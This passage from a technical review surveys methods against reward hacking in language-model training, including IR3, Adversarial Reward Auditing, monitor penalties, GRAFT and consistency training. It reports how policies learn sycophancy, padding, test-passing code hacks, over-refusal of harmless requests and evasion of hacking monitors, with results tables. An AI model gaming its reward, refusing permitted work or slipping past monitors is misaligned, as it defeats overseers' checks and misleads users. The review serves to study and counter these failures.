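Method B is the closest to repulsion, but its penalty has a minimum. Feature activations are never negative and every flagged feature raises the score, so the hacking part of the score is lowest when no flagged feature is active. The policy then gains nothing by moving further away, whereas it could with a repulsive KL term.

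Beigi and colleagues tested the methods on three problems. In the first, they could measure the true reward directly. The other two were padding and excessive refusal. The win rate in the table compares responses of equal length, and the last three columns are percentages.

| Method | True reward | Win rate | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on the flawed reward | 3.52 | 50.0 | 23.4 | 89.8 |
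| PPO with a KL penalty | 3.78 | 54.8 | 18.2 | 88.2 |
| A: clean part only | 4.21 | 63.5 | 10.8 | 90.8 |
| B: hacking part subtracted | 4.38 | 67.2 | 8.2 | 91.2 |
| C: hacking part capped | 4.35 | 68.5 | 8.8 | 90.9 |
| D: imitation of selected responses | 4.12 | 71.8 | 11.5 | 90.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from ignoring the hacking part. Method A gains 0.69 in true reward and method B gains 0.86, so the active push away from the exploit accounts for only about a fifth of B's gain. The same is roughly true of refusals. The paper ranks method D last, but D has the highest win rate in the table, so either that figure is wrong or the ranking doesn't hold for padding. The paper also reports no measure of variation between runs for the mitigation results.

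In the first problem, the rise in true reward suggests that the policy didn't switch to another exploit, because any exploit that made responses worse would have lowered true reward. The other two problems have no such check. IR3 can only target kinds of hacking that people have already noticed, because someone has to supply hacked examples first.

### A detector trained on an exploiting policy

The same group's second method doesn't need labelled hacks. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train one policy to exploit a fixed reward model and use its responses to teach a detector. The detector reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability A that a response is genuine. In the second stage, a new policy trains on the reward

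$$R_{gated}=R\cdot A^{\gamma}$$

where γ controls how harshly the method treats suspected exploits.

In a test with 500 genuine and 500 exploitative responses, all with high rewards, the reward model gave the two groups average scores of 0.91 and 0.89. The detector gave them 0.89 and 0.21. With γ = 2, a reward of 0.9 therefore becomes about 0.9 × 0.89² ≈ 0.71 for a typical genuine response and 0.9 × 0.21² ≈ 0.04 for a typical exploit. The exploit loses its reward but doesn't earn a negative one, and a response gains nothing from being unusually far from the exploits. (The formula assumes that rewards are positive. If an exploit's reward were −1, multiplying it by 0.04 would raise it.)

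The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, with separate training runs for sycophancy, padding and code. Length is in tokens, and the other columns are percentages or scores out of 100.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Average length | Code hacks | Code tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1 | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
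| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8 | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7 | 34.8 |
| Reward model retrained on exploits | 43.1 | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| Adversarial Reward Auditing | 36.4 | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

The fourth row is a control that uses the exploiting policy's responses without the detector. It shows that the responses help on their own, but that the detector adds a good deal. Sycophancy and length return almost to their levels before reinforcement learning, with little or no loss of quality, but code hacking remains nearly five times as common as it was then.

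Exploits carried over from one kind of task to another. Training the exploiting policy only on code raised its sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training it only on sycophancy raised code hacking from 4.2% to 28.3%. This suggests that a bias model trained on one exploit may also represent others.

The defence worked less evenly against exploits the detector was not trained on. A detector trained on sycophancy cut average length from 347 to 178 tokens, and one trained on length cut sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%. The sycophancy detector also cut code hacking from 61.3% to 48.2%, although it was barely better than chance at recognising code hacks. The starting rates in this test match those of Llama-2-7B, for which an ordinary KL penalty reduced code hacking to 47.9%. The detector may therefore have reduced code hacking only by shrinking the reward, which keeps the policy closer to its starting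 point. For sycophancy and length, the detectors gave much larger improvements than a KL penalty did.

### When a penalty teaches evasion

Beigi and colleagues freeze the detector in the second stage and argue that training it against an exploiting policy makes it hard to fool. Penalties based on less carefully trained detectors often fail. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes training Qwen3-4B with GRPO and subtracting a penalty whenever a *monitor*, a program that looks for hacking, flagged a response. Each experiment used ten random seeds, and on coding problems most runs still ended in hacking, whether the monitor was another language model or a probe that read the policy's activations.

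The monitors' accuracy before training poorly predicted how well they worked. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that made random mistakes, and these matched or beat real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, probably because the policy cannot learn to exploit random mistakes. Suppose a hack earns 1 and a flagged response loses 2. If a monitor misses a random tenth of all hacks, every kind of hack earns 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 on average. If it always misses one kind and catches the rest, that kind earns 1, even if it makes up only a tenth of hacks at the start.

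Larger or more frequent penalties suppressed hacking more but also encouraged evasion. When the penalty was proportional to the monitor's score and weighted most heavily, 40% of runs degenerated and the model returned only wrong answers. Dropping flagged responses from training instead of penalising them stopped the policy from shifting its internal activations to escape the probe, but hacks that the probe had never recognised still got past it. Dropping responses did not help when the monitor was a language model.

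Penalties can work, however. In a medical chat environment where the flawed reward encouraged sycophancy, Wong and colleagues used a more sensitive monitor and easier training questions, along with either a stronger language-model judge or dropping flagged responses instead of penalising them. These changes reduced sycophancy to the level of a model trained without the flaw. Similar changes removed invented facts from biographies when the monitor was a language model, but had only a small effect when it was a probe.

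### GRAFT: routing exploits into removable parameters

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a monitor only to select which parameters are trained on each response. Their method, GRAFT, never changes the reward.

GRAFT freezes the original model and adds two small sets of neurons to every layer. One, the *retain adapter*, is for the behaviour the researchers want to keep, and the other, the *forget adapter*, is for the behaviour they want to remove. In an eight-billion-parameter model, the two together add about 0.7% to the parameter count. Neither has any effect at the start. Each training step then goes as follows:

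1. The model responds to prompts from the environment with both adapters switched on, and earns the usual flawed reward.
2. The monitor flags the hacks it can recognise.
3. Unflagged responses update both adapters.
4. Flagged responses update only the forget adapter, with the gradient doubled.
5. The model also responds to prompts from an *anchor environment*, a similar task that offers no opportunity to hack. For these, only the retain adapter is on, and only the retain adapter learns.

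After the last step, the researchers delete the forget adapter. If L is the GRPO loss with both adapters on and L_R is the loss with only the retain adapter on, the gradients for the retain and forget adapters are proportional to

$$g_R=\nabla_{R}\big[L(\text{unflagged})+0\cdot L(\text{flagged})+L_R(\text{anchor})\big]$$

$$g_F=\nabla_{F}\big[L(\text{unflagged})+2\cdot L(\text{flagged})\big]$$

The doubling keeps the monitor from acting as a hidden penalty. Without it, blocking half of the update for a flagged response would make the policy learn flagged hacks more slowly than unflagged ones, which would favour hacks the monitor misses. Since the adapters are the same size, doubling the other half makes the two learning speeds roughly equal.

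GRAFT also changes how GRPO computes advantages. Take a group of four responses in which a flagged hack and an honest solution each earn 1 and two honest failures earn 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so ordinary GRPO gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. The retain adapter would learn from the three unflagged responses, whose advantages add up to −1, so on balance it would learn to make its own responses less likely. GRAFT instead subtracts the mean of the unflagged responses, 1/3, and still divides by 0.5. The honest solution then has an advantage of about +1.33 and each failure about −0.67, so the three advantages add up to zero.

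The anchor environment deals with a different problem. People will use the model without the forget adapter, but both adapters are always on in the main environment, so it never directly trains the model in its final form. Some of what the model needs for the real task could end up in the forget adapter and be lost when the researchers delete it.

### The Qwen3-8B experiment

Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on Qwen3-8B in a number puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression with a given value. The model submits its answer as code, and the environment's reward allows several kinds of hack on every prompt. The monitor flags every hack of one kind and none of the others. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model to make it explore hacking more consistently, after which it hacked on 4.7% of trajectories (complete attempts). They ran GRAFT with eight seeds and each of the other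 methods with three.

Models trained with plain GRPO hacked on most trajectories, almost always in the way the monitor could flag. Two of the three runs also collapsed, and their solve rates on an unhackable version of the puzzle fell far below the starting model's. Adding a penalty eliminated the flagged kind of hack, but the model learned another kind and used it on about 26% of trajectories. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. Someone who could see only the reward and the monitor's flags would have chosen this model as the best alternative to GRAFT and might have thought it free of hacks.

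With GRAFT, the model used the flagged kind of hack on up to 38% of trajectories while both adapters were on. Deleting the forget adapter reduced hacking of all kinds to 1.6%, below the starting rate. The solve rate on the unhackable puzzle was higher than the starting model's, by about 16 points according to the text and 19 points (79.2% against 60.2%) according to an appendix table.

In a control where both adapters learned from every response, deleting one still left hacking on about 22% of trajectories, so the routing was essential. A second control, trained only on the ordinary programming problems of the anchor environment, learned no hacking but barely improved its solve rate. Anchoring was unnecessary here. Without it, GRAFT had a solve rate of 77.8% and a hack rate of 0.4%, which Ward and colleagues do not consider significantly different from the results with anchoring.

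The forget adapter also affected hacking in other coding tasks. On a hackable set of programming problems, the model hacked 39.6% of the time with both adapters on, compared with 11.5% for the starting model. It mostly used a kind of hack that it could not have practised on the number puzzle. Deleting the forget adapter lowered the rate to 9.9%. These results are the best evidence in the paper that the adapter had learned something broader than one trick. However, Ward and colleagues also tried five prompt formats that differed more from the training format. In four of them, the hack rate with both adapters on was within about two points of the starting model's, and the only effect of deleting the forget adapter was to lower task performance by three to seven points.

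### Inoculation prompting and preventative steering

Two other methods also induce the unwanted behaviour during training, then remove what induced it. *Inoculation prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, and leaves it out when people use the model. Because the instruction already makes the behaviour likely, training should change the model's ordinary habits less. *Preventative steering* adds a fixed vector to the model's activations during training and removes it afterwards. Ward and colleagues computed the vector from the average difference between the model's activations when it hacked and when it didn't.

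On the number puzzle, both methods reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it, and both had lower solve rates than GRAFT. In a variant where only half of the prompts allowed hacks, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT on both hacking and solve rate. The comparison on the original puzzle may also be slightly unfair to inoculation prompting, because Ward and colleagues tuned the learning rate for GRAFT and preventative steering but reused the plain GRPO rate for inoculation prompting. That rate was three times GRAFT's, and two of three plain GRPO runs had collapsed at it.

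Other results for inoculation prompting are mixed. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which introduced the number puzzle, reports that two models hacked almost every time with the instruction and almost never without it. Wichers and colleagues found that the method worked in four settings, and that instructions protected better when they elicited the behaviour more strongly before training. But *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that models trained this way on coding tasks still hacked 23% to 45% of the time, depending on the system prompt in testing. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), versions of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code with an inoculation prompt misbehaved under some other system prompts, including harmless ones.

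These failures suggest that deleting an adapter may have an advantage over removing an instruction, which leaves all the trained parameters in place, so another prompt may still bring the behaviour back. Deletion removes the adapter's parameters, but this helps only if the behaviour was confined to them.

### Smaller environments and a larger model

Ward and colleagues also trained SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model, in six simple environments, with tasks such as adding numbers, sorting lists and answering questions about cities. Half of the prompts in each environment allowed hacks, and the monitor always missed some forms of hacking. Penalising or dropping flagged responses left high rates of unflagged hacking. After deletion, the GRAFT models hacked less than the models from any other method. They did better at the real task than the untrained model, but often worse than models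 trained with a penalty.

GRAFT still used some penalties in these environments. Ward and colleagues ran the anchor steps in the same environment as the main steps, instead of a separate one, and penalised flagged responses during the anchor steps. These steps supplied 128 responses for every 512 in the main steps. Anchoring mattered much more here than it did for Qwen3-8B. Without it, performance on the real task fell almost to zero in two environments and below the untrained model's in a third.

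GRAFT also failed in two ways in the small environments. In the addition task, after the forms that the monitor could and couldn't see were swapped, the trained model hacked about 60% of the time. In a harder version of the sorting task, the policy came to hack on every prompt, which left no honest answers for training to reinforce. A penalty did slightly better there because it made honest answers worth trying.

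In a larger test using supervised training, Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on recorded attempts at coding tasks, half of which contained hacks, and labelled a random fifth of the hacks for the forget adapter. When a prompt explicitly asked for hacks, the GRAFT model produced none on 99 new tasks. The untrained model and a model trained only on honest attempts each hacked on about 30%, and GRAFT without routing did so on about 80%. With ordinary prompts, most methods, including gradient ascent, hacked on fewer than 5% of tasks. Gradient ascent reverses the training signal on labelled hacks and is the closest method in the study to repulsion. Each method had only one training run, and random labels are easier to work with than a monitor that always misses the same kind of hack.

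### Where an unlisted hack ends up

GRPO standardises rewards within each group, which helps explain why the penalty moved Qwen3-8B to a different hack. Suppose all eight responses to a puzzle are hacks, seven of the flagged kind and one of another kind. Without a penalty, the rewards are all equal, so the policy learns nothing from the group. With a penalty on the seven, the remaining hack has an advantage of √7 ≈ 2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. The size of the penalty cancels out when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which fits Ward and colleagues' finding that changing it made little difference. The move to a different hack resembles reward bias substitution, in which correcting one flaw in a reward shifts the policy to another.

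A repulsive KL term could have the same effect. If the bias model had learned only the flagged hack, it would assign a low probability to both an honest solution and an unlisted hack, so repulsion would favour both. The reward would then favour the unlisted hack, because it is rewarded every time and an honest attempt sometimes fails. Repulsion would discourage the unlisted hack only if the bias model had generalised enough to assign it a high probability too.

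Ward and colleagues suggest three ways GRAFT could keep unlisted hacks out of the final model. First, a policy that already earns full reward from the flagged hack gains nothing by finding another, as in the group of eight without a penalty. This probably explains the Qwen3-8B result, since unlisted hacks never became common there, even with both adapters on. The low final rate therefore doesn't show that deletion can remove unlisted hacks once a policy has learned them.

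The other two explanations require the forget adapter to generalise. It might make unlisted hacks likely enough that they produce only small updates to the retain adapter, or it might absorb most of each update because it already contains the relevant features. (The product of experts similarly lets a bias model account for the shortcut, then discards the bias model.) In some of the small environments, the policy used unlisted hacks throughout training and deleting the forget adapter still removed them, so at least one of these effects seems to occur. But Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak, and the 60% hack rate in the altered addition task shows that generalisation can fail.

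GRAFT and repulsion thus both depend on whether a model that has learned the known exploit also represents the unknown ones. If it doesn't, GRAFT leaves the unknown exploits as rewarding as before, while a penalty or a repulsive term can make them relatively more attractive.

Ward and colleagues chose environments and monitors in which penalties were known to fail, and they don't estimate how often penalties fail in practice. Their monitors in reinforcement learning were simple rules with deliberate blind spots, the tasks took a single turn, and the largest model had eight billion parameters. None of these papers compares isolation with a repulsive KL term. The number puzzle would suit such a test. One could train a bias model on the flagged hacks, freeze it, repel Qwen3-8B from it during GRPO, and check whether the rate of unlisted hacks is closer to the penalty's 26% or to GRAFT's 1.6%,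 which covers all kinds of hacks.

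## Does the benefit extend past the targeted shortcut?

Ward and colleagues counted every kind of hack, including the kinds their monitor couldn't see. Most work on training against a known shortcut measures only that shortcut or overall accuracy, so it is easy to credit a method with more than the evidence supports. Saying that such a method works could mean any of four things:

- The model uses the shortcut less on the task it trained on.
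- It gets more of that task's bias-conflicting examples right.
- It gets more questions right on other tasks.
- It uses other shortcuts less.

One way to measure how much a model uses a shortcut is to change only the shortcut feature and count how often the model's answer changes. A model that rarely uses the shortcut can still be inaccurate, as Nam and Demszky's constant-rating models were.

Higher accuracy on bias-conflicting examples doesn't guarantee that the model has learned the skill, either. A network trained to ignore location in Geirhos and colleagues' star-and-moon pictures might count white pixels instead. It would do well when the shapes were moved but fail when their size changed. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a review of the field, argues that tests on known shortcuts can confirm that a model avoids them, but not that it relies on relevant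 features.

VideoThinker also improved on other benchmarks, but this doesn't show that it relies less on shortcuts, because a model can score higher by relying on them more. Suppose a benchmark has a shortcut of its own that gives the right answer to 80% of the questions, while proper reasoning gets 60% right. A model that takes the shortcut on half the questions scores 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 60% = 70%. If training leads it to take the shortcut on 80% of them, it scores 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 60% = 76%.

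### Images with several shortcuts

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) reported in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that reducing an image classifier's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another. One of their test sets, UrbanCars, has two shortcuts, the background and an object beside the car. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) used UrbanCars to test Just Train Twice, a close relative of Learning from Failure that trains a classifier with extra weight on the examples an earlier classifier got wrong. Just Train Twice closed the accuracy gap due to the background but widened the gap due to the object to 16.4 points. Accuracy on the hardest combination of background and object still rose from 20.0% to 71.2%.

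Alavi explains the effect with a simple linear model. The skill and each shortcut have a strength s, and the classifier is right when

$$s_{skill}+\sum_{\text{agree}}s_j-\sum_{\text{mislead}}s_j>0$$

where the sums run over the shortcuts that training has not dealt with. Suppose the skill has strength 1, the background 2 and a watermark 1.5. On a picture where the background misleads and the watermark agrees with the right label, the total is 1 + 1.5 − 2 = 0.5, so the classifier is right. Removing the watermark's influence leaves 1 − 2 = −1, and the classifier is now wrong. The watermark had been cancelling part of the background's effect. On a picture where both mislead, the total improves from −2.5 to −1. The worst case therefore never gets worse in this model, though individual groups of pictures can.

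Results on photographs of birds with these two shortcuts were much as predicted. Alavi removed a shortcut by editing the training pictures so that it no longer indicated the label. Removing the background shortcut lowered accuracy on pictures with only a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Removing the watermark shortcut lowered accuracy on pictures with only a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Accuracy on the worst group still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background shortcut removed, to 85.8% with the watermark shortcut removed, and to 98.2% with both removed.

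A harsher test used pictures of cats and dogs with eight artificial shortcuts, such as a coloured border. Removing four of them lowered accuracy by an average of 42.4 points over five seeds on pictures where only the other four were misleading. Accuracy fell significantly on 11 of the 15 groups of such pictures and improved on none. This is clear evidence that the benefit does not automatically extend to other shortcuts, although Alavi had made the skill hard to learn. In a version with four shortcuts, each shortcut was stronger than the skill, which gave only about 73% accuracy on its own. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Alavi discloses that AI tools helped formulate the theory, draft the proofs and design the experiments.

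Alavi's explanation applies to repulsion if repulsion weakens one shortcut and leaves the skill unchanged. The linear model assumes that removing a shortcut doesn't change the skill's strength. In reinforcement learning, the skill might change too, because losing a shortcut increases the incentive to develop it. How shortcuts interact is poorly understood even for classifiers. *MiMu* (2025), which introduced a method for reducing several shortcuts at once, leaves the question to future work.

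### A length penalty that lowered factual accuracy

A similar problem can arise when researchers correct a reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on general instructions. Their reward came from a separate reward model, minus a penalty for length:

$$\tilde R(x,y)=R_{RM}(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens in }y}{100}$$

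They trained with three values of λ, using four random seeds for each and 600 steps per run. They then tested the models on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, and on TriviaQA, where the model has to generate an answer and give its confidence.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
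| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended. Training without the penalty left factual accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. Testing only multiple-choice accuracy would not have revealed the damage.

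Lamparth and colleagues conclude that training pressure moved from length to confidence. They suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging, which takes words, and that reward models already tend to score confident answers higher. The evidence that the penalty did damage is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. At λ = 8, the gap between confidence and accuracy widened from 24 points to 43, and lower accuracy accounted for 15 of the 19 added points. The researchers didn't test whether the policy was exploiting the reward model's bias toward confident answers, or whether it had started refusing questions. The size of the drop in accuracy is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%.

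### Why a fixed test set can miss the problem

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one. Their proof gives each response three features, which can represent length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone, but the reward model adds up all three. The correction removes length from the sum.

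Training then optimises the corrected reward, with attraction of weight β to a reference model. Suppose the features of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution, each with variance 1. The best policy's average features shift in proportion to their correlations with whatever the reward includes. If ρ is the correlation of a feature with length in the reference model's responses, removing length from the reward changes that feature's average by −ρ/β. The proof uses four reference models:

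| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5/β | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5/β | +0.5/β | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | Slightly positive | −0.5/β | Slightly negative | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5/β | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the test set are the same in all four cases, so every score on the test set is the same too, even if the testers know each response's true quality. The outcome depends on whether the reference model's longer responses tend to be better or worse, and the test set contains no information about that. (The argument requires a test set that doesn't come from the reference model. If it does, one can in principle reweight the responses to predict the result.)

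The name "substitution" is slightly misleading because the definition counts any change in an untargeted feature. In the proof's example, confidence falls. It would rise if length and confidence were negatively correlated, as the explanation about hedging requires.

The remedy is to measure both true quality and the untargeted features on the trained policy's responses. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods for correcting such biases and found none with enough reported results to rule out substitution. The theorem assumes attraction to a reference model, so it doesn't cover CDPO, which has none. But the same measurements are still needed, because low similarity to the bias model on a fixed set of questions wouldn't show what else the policy had learned.

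The same paper gives a practical example of this gap. One published correction fits a curve of reward against length over many prompts and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, this reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. Lamparth and colleagues then used the corrected reward models for *best-of-N* selection, which samples several responses to a prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one. They sampled 64 responses per prompt and measured the correlation between reward and length among responses to the same prompt. The table shows the four more recent reward models. The win rate compares the selected responses with those the uncorrected reward model would have selected, adjusting for length, so 50% means no change.

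| Reward model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% |

The conference abstract of *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that bias returned in three of the four cases. This is correct for dependence on length, which became stronger in every case but the Llama-based Skywork model. But quality fell in only two cases, and the reward model with the strongest remaining dependence on length had the best win rate.

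The correction can overshoot. Suppose that, across all prompts, an extra 100 tokens goes with one extra point of reward, mostly because some prompts invite responses that are both longer and better. Among responses to a single prompt, an extra 100 tokens might go with only 0.3 points. Subtracting a full point per 100 tokens would then penalise longer responses by 0.7 points per 100 tokens when selecting among responses to the same prompt. On GSM8K's mathematics problems the error went the other way, and all five corrected reward models favoured longer responses.

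A second correction, which removes a length-related direction from the reward model's internal representation, did better. It reduced dependence on length among responses to the same AlpacaEval prompt for all five reward models and improved the win rate for four. Its designers estimated the direction by comparing long and short responses to the same prompt, which may explain the better result. Three of its designers also co-wrote this comparison.

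### Consistency training and biases left out of training

The best evidence for transfer to other shortcuts comes from a method without repulsion. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, start with a model's tendency to agree with an answer the user suggests. They ask GPT-3.5 Turbo a question and save its response. They then add a sentence suggesting a randomly chosen answer, and train the model to give the saved response anyway. The loss is

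$$-\log\pi_\theta(y_{clean}\mid x_{biased})$$

where y_clean is the saved response and x_biased is the question with the suggestion added. This resembles Debiasing-DPO without the rejected response. It needs no right answers, because the model supplies its own targets.

Chua and colleagues trained on this one bias and tested eight others, using new question sets. They measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt was biased towards it. For the "Are you sure?" and answer-order biases, they instead measured how often the model changed its answer. They also trained a control model for as long on its own ordinary responses. The figures are percentages, averaged over eight training runs for each trained model.

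| Bias | Untrained | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Model has to explain a wrong answer attributed to it | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| An example in the prompt gives a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Prompt contains an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| A black square marks the answer | 52 | 34 | 21 |
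| Outcomes of earlier bets suggest the wrong judgement | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| An irrelevant fact mentions one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Order of the answers | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight untrained biases | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The average fell by 37% from the untrained model's level, or 29% from the control's. The benefit extended to biases left out of training when something in the prompt pointed to an answer, but the method did not reduce bias from the order of the answers, where there is no such cue to ignore. The model may have learned a fairly general rule about disregarding hints, which would not help with a shortcut like describing a video.

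Variety in the training data also mattered. Chua and colleagues used 64 paraphrases of the suggestion and a negated version. With a single version, the average bias fell by only 20%, compared with 12% for the control. Training a bias model on several forms of the shortcut might also give broader results, though nobody has tested this with repulsion.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) extended the idea to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training. It compared matching the model's responses across clean and altered prompts with matching its internal activations. Matching responses protected better against jailbreaks, while matching activations barely changed how often the model refused harmless requests.

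Later results were less favourable. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven kinds of consistency training on 108 models that they had trained to misbehave. Chua and colleagues' method reduced reward hacking by 48.5 percentage points on average but increased sycophancy by 10.0 points. Matching activations reduced reward hacking by 55.2 points and increased sycophancy by 18.8. Training models on their own responses reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points and had little effect on sycophancy.

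Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy increased because these models were already sycophantic on the clean prompts, so consistency training taught them to be sycophantic everywhere. That is a risk for any method that uses a model's own responses as targets. But their sample clean prompt only asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers, so it contains no opinion to agree with. The explanation applies to that prompt only if the models had learned to praise the user whatever the prompt. In a separate comparison across five other consistency methods, sycophancy increased by 19.8 points in Llama base models and hardly changed in instruction-tuned versions.

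One of the four faults was a dataset shortcut like those in earlier sections. In the training data, restaurant reviews that mentioned the ambiance tended to have scores of 3 or 4, and the test data reversed this. Across all methods, reliance on the shortcut fell in half the runs and rose in the other half. Chua and colleagues' method reduced it by 13.2 points on average, but it helped in only 14 of 20 runs, a result that could easily be due to chance.

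Consistency training also affected behaviour it didn't target. On StrongREJECT, a test of compliance with harmful requests, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs.

### Comparing the cases

The table compares the main methods by how they obtain the bias model, what pushes the primary model away from the shortcut, and what pulls it towards good behaviour. "Own shortcut" means the researchers measured use of the targeted shortcut, and "conflicting examples" means accuracy on examples where that shortcut fails.

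| Method | Source of the bias model | Push | Pull | What the tests covered | Informative controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of experts | Classifier given only shortcut features | None; the bias model absorbs part of the error | Right labels | Conflicting examples | Training data without the shortcut |
| Learning from Failure | Classifier that favours easy examples | None; easy examples get less weight | Right labels | Conflicting examples | Biased classifier with an ordinary loss |
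| VideoThinker | Model trained on questions without their conditions | KL term without a limit | Reward for right answers | Other tasks | Other targets, flipped sign, three weights |
| PAPO | Policy with a masked picture | KL term without a limit | Reward and reference model | Other tasks | GRPO without the reference model; several masks |
| CPPO | Policy with most of the picture hidden | Loss that fades with distance | Reward and a mildly altered picture | Other tasks | Longer GRPO training; parts added singly |
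| ADPO | Policy with a corrupted video | KL term, with the corrupted side fixed | Reward | Own shortcut, conflicting examples | Weights from zero upwards; three runs |
| Debiasing-DPO | Same model given an irrelevant sentence | DPO loss that fades with distance | Neutral reasoning and expert ratings | Own shortcut, other shortcuts | Supervised training alone |
| C2PO | GPT-4o writing biased reasoning | Preference loss | Sound reasoning | Own shortcut, conflicting examples, other tasks | Other preference methods; parts removed |
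| IR3 | Comparison of the policy before and after RLHF | Hacking part subtracted from the reward | Clean part of the reward | Own shortcut | Clean part alone |
| Adversarial Reward Auditing | Policy trained to exploit the reward | Lower reward for suspected exploits | Remaining reward | Own shortcut, other shortcuts | Exploits used without the detector |
| GRAFT | Adapter that learns the hacks | None; researchers delete the adapter | Reward | Own shortcut, other shortcuts | Adapters without routing; eight seeds |
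| Consistency training on suggested answers | Not needed | None | Model's own unbiased response | Own shortcut, other shortcuts | Self-training; eight runs |
| Length penalty in GRPO | Not needed | Fixed cost per token | Score from a reward model | Own shortcut, other shortcuts | Zero penalty; four seeds |

The table lists no test on other shortcuts for any method with a KL push. The evidence comes from methods related to the two-stage recipe, most of which show partial transfer to similar shortcuts. The benefit of Debiasing-DPO carried over from a teacher's experience to their education, but not reliably to flattery. The benefit of Adversarial Reward Auditing carried over better between sycophancy and length than to code. Consistency training helped with other hints but not with the order of the answers. Training against He and colleagues' hypothesis-only bias model also happened to reduce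 errors due to word overlap.

The pull leaves the model more freedom in some methods than in others. Consistency training and Debiasing-DPO give the model a complete response to imitate, which leaves less room for a new shortcut if that response is sound. A reward for the final answer, or a score from a flawed reward model, leaves much more room. The length penalty harmed accuracy under such a reward, and Qwen3-8B switched to an unpenalised hack. VideoThinker also relies on a reward for final answers, so testing for other shortcuts is more important there than in consistency training. However, these methods differ in many other ways, and no experiment has changed only the pull.

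In control experiments, the repulsive objective itself has often accounted for less of the improvement than it first seemed to, as with VideoThinker and PAPO. ADPO is the main exception, since its results improved as the repulsion weight increased, up to a point.

### Tests for a claim of debiasing

A claim that repulsion removed a shortcut should survive the following tests.

- Report accuracy separately for bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples, before training, after ordinary GRPO and after debiasing. If the improvement is confined to bias-aligned examples, the method has taught something other than independence from the shortcut.
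- Repel the policy from the wrong model. A good choice would be a copy of the bias model's starting point, trained for as long on the same kind of data but without the shortcut. If the gain is just as large, the shortcut in the bias model wasn't responsible.
- Flip the sign, and also set the weight to zero. If attraction to the bias model helps as much as repulsion, the direction of the push doesn't matter. If a weight of zero does as well, there is no need for the bias model at all.
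- Rebalance the data and run ordinary GRPO. Alavi describes simple balancing as a strong baseline for classifiers, and anyone who can sort examples to train a bias model can usually do this too. CLEVRER has about 4,800 inferential training questions by Wu and colleagues' count, more than enough for a set of 500 of each type. If GRPO on that set matches the debiased model, the second model and the risk of collapse aren't worth it.
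- Repeat each run with several random seeds. If runs of the same method have a standard deviation of two points, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of 2 × √(2/5) ≈ 1.3 points. A two-point advantage would then be weak evidence, and an advantage that changes sign between seeds would count against the claim.
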